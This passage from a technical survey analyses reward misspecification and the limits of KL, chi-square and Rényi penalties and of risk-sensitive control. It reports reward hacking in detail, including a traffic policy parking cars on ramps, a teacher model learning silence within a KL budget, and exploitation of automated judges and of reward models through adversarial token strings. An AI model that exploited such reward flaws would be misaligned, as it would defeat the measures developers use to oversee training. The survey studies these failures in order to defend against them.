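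STARC gives the correct answer as long as the crash probability is correct. But if a developer computes the distance in a world model where q is one in a million, and the true p is one in 10,000, the fast road's true expected loss is 100 under the crash penalty and still 1 under the toll. With a loss of 5 on the slow road, the two rewards favor different roads. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Wherever two environments' transition probabilities differ, rewards that are equivalent in the first can have any expected values in the second. An error in the world model can therefore hide an error in the reward. EPIC avoids this problem because it does not depend on the dynamics.

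Catastrophes also enlarge STARC's scale. Let p be one in 10,000, and let the learned reward give the slow road a penalty of 200 instead of 5. The planner takes the fast road and loses 95 per trip. But if some policy can guarantee a crash on every trip, the range of values is about 1,000,000 per trip, and 95 is less than 0.01 per cent of it. The distance between the two rewards has to be correspondingly small. The simulation lemma had the same difficulty with rewards rescaled to a fixed range.

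STARC metrics are also hard to estimate in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it at 0.90, although the exact distance is zero. They estimated the distance to a reversed reward at 1.71. The estimates ranked five reward functions sensibly, but they are too noisy to certify a reward as safe.

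### When the policy leaves the data

Designers often choose a stand-in reward because it tracks what they want in ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define such a stand-in as one that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy. In their traffic simulator, the true aim is short commutes, and average speed is a good stand-in while people drive normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed parked cars on the on-ramps so that the highway flowed freely, and its true reward was about 25 times worse than the base policy's. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the correlation does not constrain the true reward in states the base policy never visits, so the true reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

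Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study the same failure in language models trained against an automated judge. They assume that training multiplies the probability of each output by exp(β × score) and then rescales, which is the exact solution when a KL penalty holds the model near its starting point. The regret is then at most

(β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the judge's error

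where the variance is over the outputs that experts have labelled. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under a set of possible trained models and its probability of being chosen for labelling.

In their stylised example, the experts and the judge both score good outputs 0. Bad outputs deserve −1, but the judge gives them a positive score. Suppose that score is 1 and the untrained model produces one bad output in a million. The judge's mean squared error is then 0.000004. Training raises the share of bad outputs to 2 per cent at β = 10 and to 99.8 per cent at β = 20. Both cases include the KL penalty, which can offer even less protection when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

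More labels help only if they cover the outputs that a trained model might produce. Suppose the bad outputs come in 100 equally likely varieties and each label corrects the judge on one variety. By their theorem, even after 71 million labels on the untrained model's outputs, there is a 95 per cent chance that a model trained at β = 20 would still produce bad outputs at least 98 per cent of the time. About 1,500 labels are enough if the developer draws the outputs from the "envelope", a distribution that covers every model that training might plausibly produce. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced the exploitation of its errors, while correcting it with samples from the untrained model did not.

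The method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, and Dandapanthula and colleagues accept that one typically cannot verify this. It also requires a safe way to produce bad outputs. A doctor can read a dangerous clinical note without harming anyone, but a car would have to crash in simulation, and the label would then depend on the simulator.

### Comparisons lose the size of a catastrophe

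So far the expert could report the true reward as a number. People usually compare two outcomes instead, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, derives the standard reward model from the Bradley-Terry model of such choices. If two outcomes have rewards r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A reward gap of 10 gives a probability of 0.99995, and a gap of 1,000,000 gives one that a computer would round to 1. Suppose the true gap between a safe trip and a crash is 1,000,000, but the gap in the learned reward is 10. Correcting this would lower the log-loss by only 0.000045 per comparison. A planner using the learned reward would take the fast road to avoid a loss of 5, unless more than half of fast trips ended in a crash.

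More comparisons of the same kind hardly help. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the gap exceeds 10, a developer needs about 66,000 comparisons in which nobody prefers the crash, and for a gap above 20, about 1.5 billion. Ordinary labelling mistakes make this unachievable, because labellers who click the wrong button once in 1,000 times produce an apparent gap of 6.9 however bad the crash is.

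Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the problem to the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. The error in a reward gap is roughly the error in the predicted preference divided by the slope, and the slope is about 5,500 times smaller at a gap of 10 than at zero. Earlier guarantees therefore needed a number of samples that grew exponentially with the range of rewards. Their algorithm compares new answers with those of a periodically updated model, which keeps the comparisons close, so the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. This is a real improvement for finding the best answer, but close comparisons between good answers don't directly measure how bad the worst answer is. A planner needs to know that whenever an action carries even a small risk of the worst outcome.

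*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also recommends comparing outcomes with similar rewards. In principle, one could compare a series of intermediate accidents, from a scratch to a fatal crash, and add up the gaps in reward. With steps of 3, a gap of 1,000,000 would take over 300,000 steps. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that chaining extreme preferences is also fragile. For example, two models might both assign a probability of 0.02 to people preferring k to j, but differ on whether people prefer i to k, with the first assigning 0.9999 and the second 0.9801. The first model then implies a 99.5 per cent probability that people prefer i to j, while the second implies 50 per cent.

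Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a medical version of the problem. Nearly everyone prefers an answer with a spelling mistake corrected, and nearly everyone prefers one with dangerously wrong medical advice corrected, so a Bradley-Terry model treats the two corrections as equally important. They prove that no algorithm using only such choices can always pick the best available model. As a remedy, they collected over 25,000 judgments of how much labellers would pay for the better answer. On held-out data, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on choices alone. The amounts were hypothetical and thin-tailed, so they provide little evidence about whether people could price something a million times worse than a delay.

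### Comparing gambles

People can also choose between gambles, and these choices can reveal how large a loss they consider a crash to be. Suppose someone must choose between a certain loss of 5 and a one-in-1,000 chance of a crash. If a crash is a loss of 10, the gamble has an expected loss of 0.01 and they should take it. If a crash is a loss of 1,000,000, the expected loss is 1,000 and they should refuse. One answer therefore distinguishes two values that billions of comparisons between certain outcomes could not. If the probability is adjusted until the person is indifferent, the loss from a crash equals 5 divided by that probability, so indifference at five in a million means a loss of 1,000,000. Five consistent answers would narrow any loss between 10 and 1,000,000 to within a factor of two.

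Von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical method uses preferences between lotteries to measure how much better one outcome is than another. Skalse and colleagues (2022) applied it to reward learning. They prove that preferences between all lotteries over trajectories determine the reward on every reachable transition, up to potential shaping and a positive scale factor. Perfectly reliable comparisons of outcomes that involve no chance may reveal only the order of those outcomes. Bradley-Terry choices also reveal the sizes of the differences in theory, but only with unlimited data and errors that follow the assumed formula exactly.

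The theorem assumes that people weigh outcomes in proportion to their probability. If someone reacts the same way to risks of five in a million and fifty in a million, the penalty for a crash inferred from their reactions is uncertain by a factor of ten. That is a serious error, but far smaller than the factor of 100,000 between 10 and 1,000,000.

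## Penalties that keep a policy close to a trusted one

A policy trained on a flawed reward does the most damage when it moves into situations where the flaw is large. Developers of language models therefore usually penalize the policy for moving away from a *base policy*, typically an earlier version of the model that learned to imitate good answers. The penalty is usually proportional to a KL divergence, which gives little weight to rare events. This matters more in training a policy than in forecasting, because training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward overrates.

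### The KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, a learned reward model scores them, and training raises the average score. Without restraint, the model can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations in 2026 use a KL penalty against this. If π is the trained policy, π₀ the base policy and U the learned reward, training maximises

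E[U] − λ KL(π||π₀)

where the average is over answers from π, and λ is the price of each nat of divergence. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the score usually arrives at the end of an answer, while the penalty accrues with every token (a word or part of a word). For each token, it is λ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities.

The exact solution again multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential of its score, here exp(U/λ). With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores one point too high becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others. The earlier two-outcome formulas apply with π in place of P and π₀ in place of Q, so a KL of 0.01 lets the policy raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to 0.00157, and a KL of 13.8 lets it give that answer every time.

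### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether the penalty still protects against heavy-tailed errors in the reward. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. They first prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

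The proof moves a little probability very far out. Suppose that under the base policy the reward exceeds t with probability t⁻², for every t above 1. A new policy raises this probability to 10/t, making all answers above t more likely by the same factor and all others slightly less likely. Answers above t score 2t on average, so the average reward rises by about 20 whatever t is. The KL divergence is

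(10/t) log((10/t)/t⁻²) + (1 − 10/t) log((1 − 10/t)/(1 − t⁻²))

If the base tail is e⁻ᵗ instead, the same move raises the average reward by about 10. The logarithm in the first term is then close to t, which cancels the t in 10/t.

| Level t | Probability moved above t | KL, base tail t⁻² | KL, base tail e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10.0 |
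| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the gain of 20 incurs almost no KL penalty. Moving 1,000/t instead of 10/t makes the gain a hundred times larger, and the KL still falls to zero as t grows. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum, however large the penalty weight λ. The same property made expected loss unbounded within small KL neighbourhoods of heavy-tailed models.

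The second theorem shows that the average of a light-tailed quantity, by contrast, can hardly change if the KL is small. Suppose the true value V is normally distributed under the base policy with standard deviation 1. A divergence of D can then raise its average by at most √(2D), which is 0.15 at t = 10,000 and 0.017 at t = 1,000,000. Nearly all of the gain of 20 must therefore come from the error X. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

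The third theorem extends the result from reward distributions to language models. A language model writes one token at a time, each choice leads to exactly one longer text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore make every text that scores above t more likely by the same factor, then calculate the token probabilities that produce this distribution. The divergence between the two policies over whole texts equals the divergence between their reward distributions, so the table applies unchanged.

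The fourth theorem shows that the penalty works when X and V are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. The true value of the optimal policy then grows without limit as λ falls to zero. If X and V are also normally distributed, the optimal policy raises the average of each by its own variance divided by λ. For example, if both variances are 1 and λ is 0.5, the learned reward rises by 4, of which 2 is real improvement, and the KL divergence is 4.

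The fourth theorem requires a tail that falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does. An exponential tail just misses this condition, although it counts as light by the definition Kwa and colleagues use. In the last column of the table, a gain of 10 requires about 10 nats of divergence, and a gain of 1,000 would require about 1,000. If λ is below 1, the policy's net gain after the penalty can therefore grow without limit.

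Assuming independence is stronger than assuming that the error averages zero at every value of V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error always averages zero, but its spread depends on V. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. Choosing only answers with extremely high scores then selects almost entirely mediocre answers with large positive errors. They put the limiting average of V at 0. It is actually 1, because the better of these mediocre answers need slightly smaller errors to score as highly, but either way V stops improving. They suspect that some kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found true quality falling as optimisation continued.

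The theorems show which policies exist, but training still has to find one. With a tail of t⁻², the base policy scores above 10,000 only once in 100 million answers, so such a score would never appear in most training runs. But a run that samples a million answers would typically include a score of about 1,000. Raising the share of such answers to 1 per cent adds 0.08 nats to the KL and about 20 to the average score, which more than offsets the penalty at any usual λ. Kwa and colleagues also expect the true value to end up near the base policy's when developers adjust λ to hold the KL at a fixed target, since the policy can then raise its score mainly by making its rare exploits more extreme.

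### The tails of reward models from 2023

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models from 2023, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which included an outlier and left it unclear whether the tail was heavy.

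They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found scored about 1.9 points above the ordinary average, but its probability under Llama was around e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL of 13.35 and gain only 0.02 points. This is encouraging, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The samples are also small. Even if none of 30,000 texts has an extreme score, such scores could still occur once in 10,000 texts.

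A heavy tail in the strict sense is impossible for a model with a limited text length, because the number of possible texts is finite. The penalty can still fail if a rare answer has an error large enough to outweigh the divergence. If one answer in a million scores 1,000 points too high, raising its probability to 1 per cent adds 10 points to the average score, with a divergence of only 0.08 nats.

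One remedy is to limit the reward, and the limit has to apply to each answer's score. If all scores lie between 0 and B, a divergence of D can raise the average score by at most B√(D/2), which is 0.07 for B = 1 and D = 0.01. Kwa and colleagues note that if developers pass only the average score through a bounded function, near-optimal policies still gain almost nothing in true value.

Limiting the reward can also remove information the designer wants the policy to use. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its rewards were clipped, the agent could receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. The same problem would arise for a car whose crash penalty was capped at 10. Clipping suits rewards whose extreme values are probably mistakes, but the crash penalty of 1,000,000 is correct.

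### Closeness to an imitator

So far the base policy has been trustworthy. In practice it is a model trained to imitate people, and staying close to the model does not guarantee staying close to the people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins with a two-outcome example. Suppose a trusted driver never makes a certain dangerous manoeuvre, while the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5 per cent. The KL divergence of the driver from the imitator, which training on the driver's behaviour reduces, is only 0.005 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the driver, because it sometimes does what the driver never does. If a policy were allowed a divergence of 0.01 nats from the imitator, it could raise the manoeuvre's probability from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent.

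A finite record of good driving can't rule out that the driver would sometimes make the manoeuvre, especially in a situation the record doesn't contain. Cohen and colleagues prove this formally for an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the driver. The imitator gives each hypothesis an initial weight of 2^(−n), where n is the length of its program in bits, then updates the weights by Bayes' theorem.

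Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first snowfall in the driver's record. For every program that predicts the driver's behaviour, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until E happens and then pursues the reward by any means. Both programs fit the evidence from before E equally well, however much of it there is. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the imitator must give the longer programs a total weight of at least 2^(−Δ). Once E happens, a trained policy can follow those programs with a total KL of about Δ bits, however long it continues.

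Δ includes the lengths of descriptions of the reward and of E, a technical term that depends on the target reward, and a constant. If Δ were 100 bits, the penalty would be 69 nats, which a policy allowed 0.01 nats per token could accumulate over 6,900 tokens.

More training data hardly helps. It only makes the remaining unprecedented events more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They point to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

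No computer can run the ideal imitator, and the theorem doesn't imply that a real training run would find the harmful policy. The theorem also matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues argue that it often is for capable agents. Still, the problem comes from the imitator's justified uncertainty, so making imitators better at prediction would not remove it.

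Replacing KL with total variation would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the base policy imitates perfectly. Moving a given amount of probability adds the same total variation whichever action receives it, so an optimiser gives all the probability it moves to the highest-scoring action. With a limit of 0.01, the car could make a forbidden manoeuvre on 1 per cent of trips although the base policy never makes it. A finite KL limit would at least rule out actions that the base policy never takes.

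### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model they described in 2024 as nearly state of the art. The trained policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1. Mixtral was also the base policy for the teacher. Instead of setting a penalty weight λ, the researchers built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation. They report three runs with a budget of 20 nats and three with 10 nats, after discarding a fourth 10-nat run that had learned too little.

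The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5, and the teacher's silence made the student more likely to stay silent. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Much of the divergence occurred in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several silences, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added very little divergence.

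A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that the base policy does in one conversation in 22,000, and 20 nats allows the same for one in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly responds to a student with silence in even one real conversation in 22,000. If they are right, the trained policy stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates.

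GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat teacher in 85 per cent of comparisons, and to the 20-nat teacher in 89 per cent. Lengthening the conversation without raising the KL budget left silence about as frequent with 10 nats and made it more frequent with 20, even though the average KL per token fell. A low KL per token is therefore weak evidence of safety over a long task, and total KL is a better measure to monitor.

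The experiment shows that a policy can sustain a simple behaviour while incurring only a small penalty, even when people would almost never behave that way. Silence is a mild failure, though, and the experiment doesn't show a policy exploiting an unprecedented event to seize control of its reward. The models are now old, but the penalty calculation doesn't depend on their ability, and a stronger optimiser would presumably find such behaviours more easily.

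### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps all the hypotheses about the trusted person that remain reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three hypotheses give braking probabilities of 1, 0.99 and 0.98, and swerving probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The imitator brakes with probability 0.98 and never swerves. With the remaining probability of 0.02, it asks a person what to do.

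If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, and it gives probability zero to any action the person would never take. So any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its KL divergence from the person, and a limit on the divergence from the imitator also limits the divergence from the person.

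The guarantee requires the plausibility threshold to be below δ times the initial weight of the true hypothesis, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour is 1,000 bits long, the threshold is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The imitator must then treat an enormous number of hypotheses as plausible, and it asks for help wherever they disagree.

An earlier theorem by Cohen and two co-authors shows that the requests become rarer, since the sum over all time of the cube of their probability is finite. The probability could still fall as slowly as t^(−0.4), which would mean about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. A car on an icy bend could not wait for the answers, though a writing assistant perhaps could.

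In 2024, nobody knew how to compute a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues mention using several models in place of the full set of hypotheses, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models may all miss the hypothesis that matters. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far a policy can surpass it.

The method protects best against actions that people never take, but people do crash. If the trusted driver crashes once in a million trips, a budget of 10 nats per trip still permits a policy that crashes on 76 per cent of trips.

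### Chi-square penalties

A chi-square penalty discourages such amplification much more strongly than KL does, because it grows with the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, while KL grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) compare the resulting policies in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight λ can make an answer up to about exp(R/λ) times as likely as under the trusted policy. Adding a chi-square term to the penalty lowers this limit to about 1 + R/λ. For R = 1 and λ = 0.05, the limits are about 485 million and 21.

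They illustrate the difference with four possible answers. The base policy gives a safe answer, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, but neither appears in the labelled data, and the reward model ranks them in the wrong order. The fourth answer is common and worthless. If each rare answer has a base probability of one in a million and λ = 0.03, the KL-penalised policy gives the bad rare answer 97 per cent of the time. Under the combined penalty, the probability of that answer is about 17 in a million.

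Raising λ to 0.1 would also fix the KL policy here, reducing the probability of the bad answer to about 300 in a million. But the developer would have to know how rare the unlabelled answers are, and a larger λ also suppresses real improvements. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no λ works well for KL. Their method, χPO, needs only a small change to a common training procedure that learns directly from people's comparisons. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, and no longer on the worst policy that training could produce. That number also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so the guarantee is of little use for a penalty of 1,000,000.

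Laidlaw and colleagues derive a chi-square penalty from the correlation between the learned and true rewards. They measure the divergence between the policies' *occupancy measures*, the discounted frequencies with which each policy visits every state and takes every action there. If the correlation under the base policy is ρ, and gains are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²))

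For ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the true reward is sure to improve if the learned reward rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations. This guarantee holds only if the new policy does only things that the base policy sometimes does.

A rare catastrophe can make ρ badly misleading. Suppose ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward is perfect except that it omits crashes, which lower the true reward by 1,000,000 and happen on one trip in 10,000. Crashes then account for nearly all the variance of the true reward, and ρ is about 0.0001. A developer who estimates ρ from 1,000 trips has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no crash, in which case the estimate is 1 and the formula gives a penalty of zero.

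Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five simulated tasks. The table gives the median true reward in three of them, at the best λ for each penalty. In the chatbot task, a larger reward model substituted for the true reward, and penalizing visits is equivalent to penalizing actions.

| Training | Traffic control | Blood glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −72,600 | 16.37 |
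| No penalty | −57,380 | −599,000 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1,330 | −73,400 | 16.81 |
| Chi-square on actions | −1,290 | −74,800 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1,250 | −48,900 | – |
| Chi-square on states and actions | −1,150 | −47,600 | – |

Any penalty was far better than none. For blood glucose, including states in the divergence mattered much more than replacing KL with chi-square. Giving slightly too little insulin at every step barely changes the distribution of actions but eventually takes the patient far outside the healthy range. The chatbot comparison is only weak evidence for chi-square, because results under KL varied by 0.27 between runs. Choosing the best λ required the true reward, which a developer would not have.

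### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues retested the occupancy method in 2026 against the worst reward consistent with a given correlation, and found that its policies still visited states the base policy never visits. The method uses a second network to estimate the ratio between the two policies' visits, and the original version trained that network too little. Training it longer reduced these visits. Their own objective, which maximises the worst-case reward directly, did even better in the worst case.

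Two features of the test limit what it can show about catastrophes. First, the worst-case score excludes trajectories that reach states the base policy never visits, because the worst possible reward there has no lower limit. Liu and colleagues reported the frequency of these trajectories separately, but a catastrophe may well occur in such a state. Second, the network detected no unfamiliar states in the pandemic and glucose tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed to recognise rare ones. A state that the base policy visits once in a million steps and the new policy once in a hundred adds 100 to the chi-square divergence, but a sample of 100,000 steps from the base policy would probably not contain it.

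A finite chi-square does not limit the gain in reward for every tail either. With the t⁻² tail from the first table, moving probability 10/t above t gives a chi-square of about 100 at every t, so the penalty for a single move no longer shrinks as t grows. But the reward's variance is infinite, and a policy that spreads the move over many levels can still gain without limit. If the variance is finite, the gain is at most √(χ² × variance).

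Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a similar limit for Rényi penalties of any order above 1. The result covers tails such as exp(−√t), which are heavy but lighter than any power law. For that tail, moving a probability of 10/t, or 0.001, above t = 10,000 gives a KL divergence of 0.09 nats but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of 86 nats. Their bound rules out unlimited gains from errors, but it stays above zero even when the divergence is zero, so it can't show that a small divergence is harmless.

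They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on artificially heavy-tailed rewards. Common open reward models looked light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they raised the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign. The eighth power leaves a score of 1 unchanged but turns a score of 3 into 6,561. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the answers. Under the KL penalty, its scores rose at first and then collapsed while the training reward kept rising. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, its scores rose and levelled off.

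In a second experiment, the heavy tail came from an attack in which the policy searched for strings of tokens, which can be meaningless to a reader, that a reward model with 8 billion parameters would overrate. Scores from an independent model again rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. This is better evidence than the artificial powers because the extreme scores came from weaknesses in an actual reward model. It also weakens the reassurance from Kwa and colleagues' tests, since a reward can look light-tailed on ordinary text and still give extreme scores to a policy that searches for them.

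However, Zhang and colleagues used a λ of 1 for every order. Rényi divergence of a higher order is never smaller than KL, so the higher orders also imposed a stricter penalty. Comparing the orders, each with its best λ, would show more clearly how much of the benefit comes from the shape of the penalty.

Some developers have stopped using the penalty for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some researchers now consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing the penalty had relatively little effect on the performance of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

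A reward of 0 or 1 can't produce the unlimited gains in Kwa and colleagues' theorems, so the case for a penalty is weaker here. But a checker can accept a wrong answer, and limiting the reward does not limit the resulting harm. If the base policy gets a wrong answer past the checker once in a million attempts, limiting the KL divergence from that policy to 1 nat keeps the rate below 10 per cent. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective stops the rate from reaching 100 per cent, and every one of those attempts would count as a success in the checker's measure of average accuracy.

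## Risk-sensitive and robust control

A penalty on divergence restrains a policy whose reward may be wrong. The same mathematics can help a planner guard against errors in its world model. In *robust control*, the planner assumes that the true distribution P may be any distribution near the model Q, and chooses the action with the lowest worst-case expected cost. For each of the usual distances, this is equivalent to treating Q as correct but adopting a particular attitude to risk. For example, a planner that guards against KL errors behaves like one that treats Q as correct and gives large costs exponentially more weight.

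### The exponential identity

Let C be the cost and let θ be a positive number that sets the planner's caution. The *entropic risk* of C under the model is

(1/θ) log E_Q[exp(θC)]

When θ is close to zero this is nearly the mean cost, and as θ grows it approaches the highest possible cost. Its connection with model error is the identity

log E_Q[exp(θC)] = sup over P of (θ E_P[C] − KL(P||Q))

where "sup" means the highest value over all distributions P. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) calls this the Donsker-Varadhan formula. Dividing both sides by θ gives it a practical meaning. An imagined opponent picks the true distribution so as to raise the planner's expected cost, but pays 1/θ for every nat by which that distribution diverges from the model. The entropic risk is the most the opponent can achieve after paying.

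Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, gives a short proof. Multiply the model's probability for each outcome by exp(θC), then divide by Z = E_Q[exp(θC)] so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Call the result P*. For every outcome, log(P*/Q) = θC − log Z, so for any distribution P with a finite divergence from Q

KL(P||Q) = KL(P||P*) + θE_P[C] − log Z

Rearranging gives

θE_P[C] − KL(P||Q) = log Z − KL(P||P*)

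KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The right-hand side is therefore highest when P = P*, where it equals log Z.

The worst-case model P* has the same exponential form as the KL-penalised policy, but it shifts probability towards the outcomes that are worst for the planner.

Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, turn the identity into a guarantee. For every θ and every true distribution P,

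E_P[C] ≤ (1/θ) log E_Q[exp(θC)] + KL(P||Q)/θ

If the planner has only an upper bound ε on the divergence, it can replace the last term with ε/θ and use the θ that gives the lowest bound. In the running example with ε = 0.01, the best θ is about 0.0000074. The entropic risk is then 213 and ε/θ is 1,359, which add up to the 1,572 found earlier for forward KL.

### Caution and the one-in-a-million crash

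In the running example, the model's mean cost for the fast road is 1. The table shows how the entropic risk changes with θ.

| θ | θ × cost of a crash | Entropic risk | Crash probability in the worst-case model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.000005 | 5 | 29 | 148 in a million |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 2,180 | 2.2% |
| 0.0000138 | 13.8 | 50,000 | 50% |
| 0.00002 | 20 | 309,000 | 99.8% |

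Doubling θ from 0.00001 to 0.00002 multiplies the entropic risk by about 140. Ordinary trips contribute about 1 to the exponential average, and the crash contributes q × exp(θ × 1,000,000). The crash contributes more than ordinary trips when θ × 1,000,000 exceeds log(1/q), which is 13.8. Beyond that point, the entropic risk is roughly 1,000,000 − 13.8/θ.

Textbooks often approximate entropic risk by the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. That works for mild, symmetrical costs, but at θ = 0.00001 it gives 6 when the actual entropic risk is 2,180.

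The planner abandons the fast road while the worst-case crash probability is still only 14 in a million. The alternative is a certain loss of 5, which has an entropic risk of 5 at every θ, and the fast road's entropic risk passes 5 when θ is about 0.0000027. If the true crash rate is one in 10,000, this small amount of caution lowers the expected loss by 95 per trip. At θ = 0.00002, however, the planner would accept a certain loss of about 34,600 to halve a one-in-a-million crash risk, although halving it lowers the model's expected loss by only 0.5.

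If the model gives the crash zero probability, no value of θ helps, as with any KL neighbourhood. A tiny probability helps little. If the model gives the crash a probability of one in a trillion, the crash adds only 0.002 to the entropic risk at θ = 0.00001.

### When the exponential average is infinite

If costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, their entropic risk is −log(1 − θ)/θ for θ between 0 and 1, and infinite for θ ≥ 1. It is 1.4 at θ = 0.5 and 4.7 at θ = 0.99. If costs are heavy-tailed, the exponential average is by definition infinite at every positive θ. Any two policies that can lead to such costs therefore have the same infinite entropic risk, which gives the planner no basis for choosing between them. *Kullback-Leibler-Quadratic Optimal Control* (2020) shows that the identity still holds in this case, with both sides infinite, but guarantees a worst-case distribution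 P* only when both sides are finite.

Capping the loss makes the average finite again, but the entropic risk can then depend mostly on the cap. For the earlier power-law model (tail index 3, mean 1.5) with θ = 0.01, the entropic risk is about 1.5 when losses are capped at 1,000 and about 7,200 when they are capped at 10,000. The mean loss is practically the same under both caps.

The average can also become infinite with well-behaved noise. If x is normal with mean zero and variance σ², and the cost is x²/2, the exponential average is 1/√(1 − θσ²), which is finite only for θ below 1/σ². A controller can reduce the variance of x, but it can't remove a disturbance that arrives after it has acted. Above some θ, therefore, every policy has an infinite cost, which Stanford lecture slides on the *Linear exponential quadratic regulator* call a "neurotic breakdown".

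### From exponential costs to hostile noise

Control engineers studied exponential costs for decades before anyone applied them to learned world models. They began with linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control and random noise. The cost is quadratic. For a car, it might add the squared distance from the middle of the lane to the squared steering effort. In the ordinary version of this problem, the best controller is the same however strong the noise is. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, minimised the expected exponential of the cost instead. The best controller was still linear, but it depended on the noise covariance. Jacobson also showed that the same controller solves a game in which a second player chooses the noise, either to help the controller or to oppose it.

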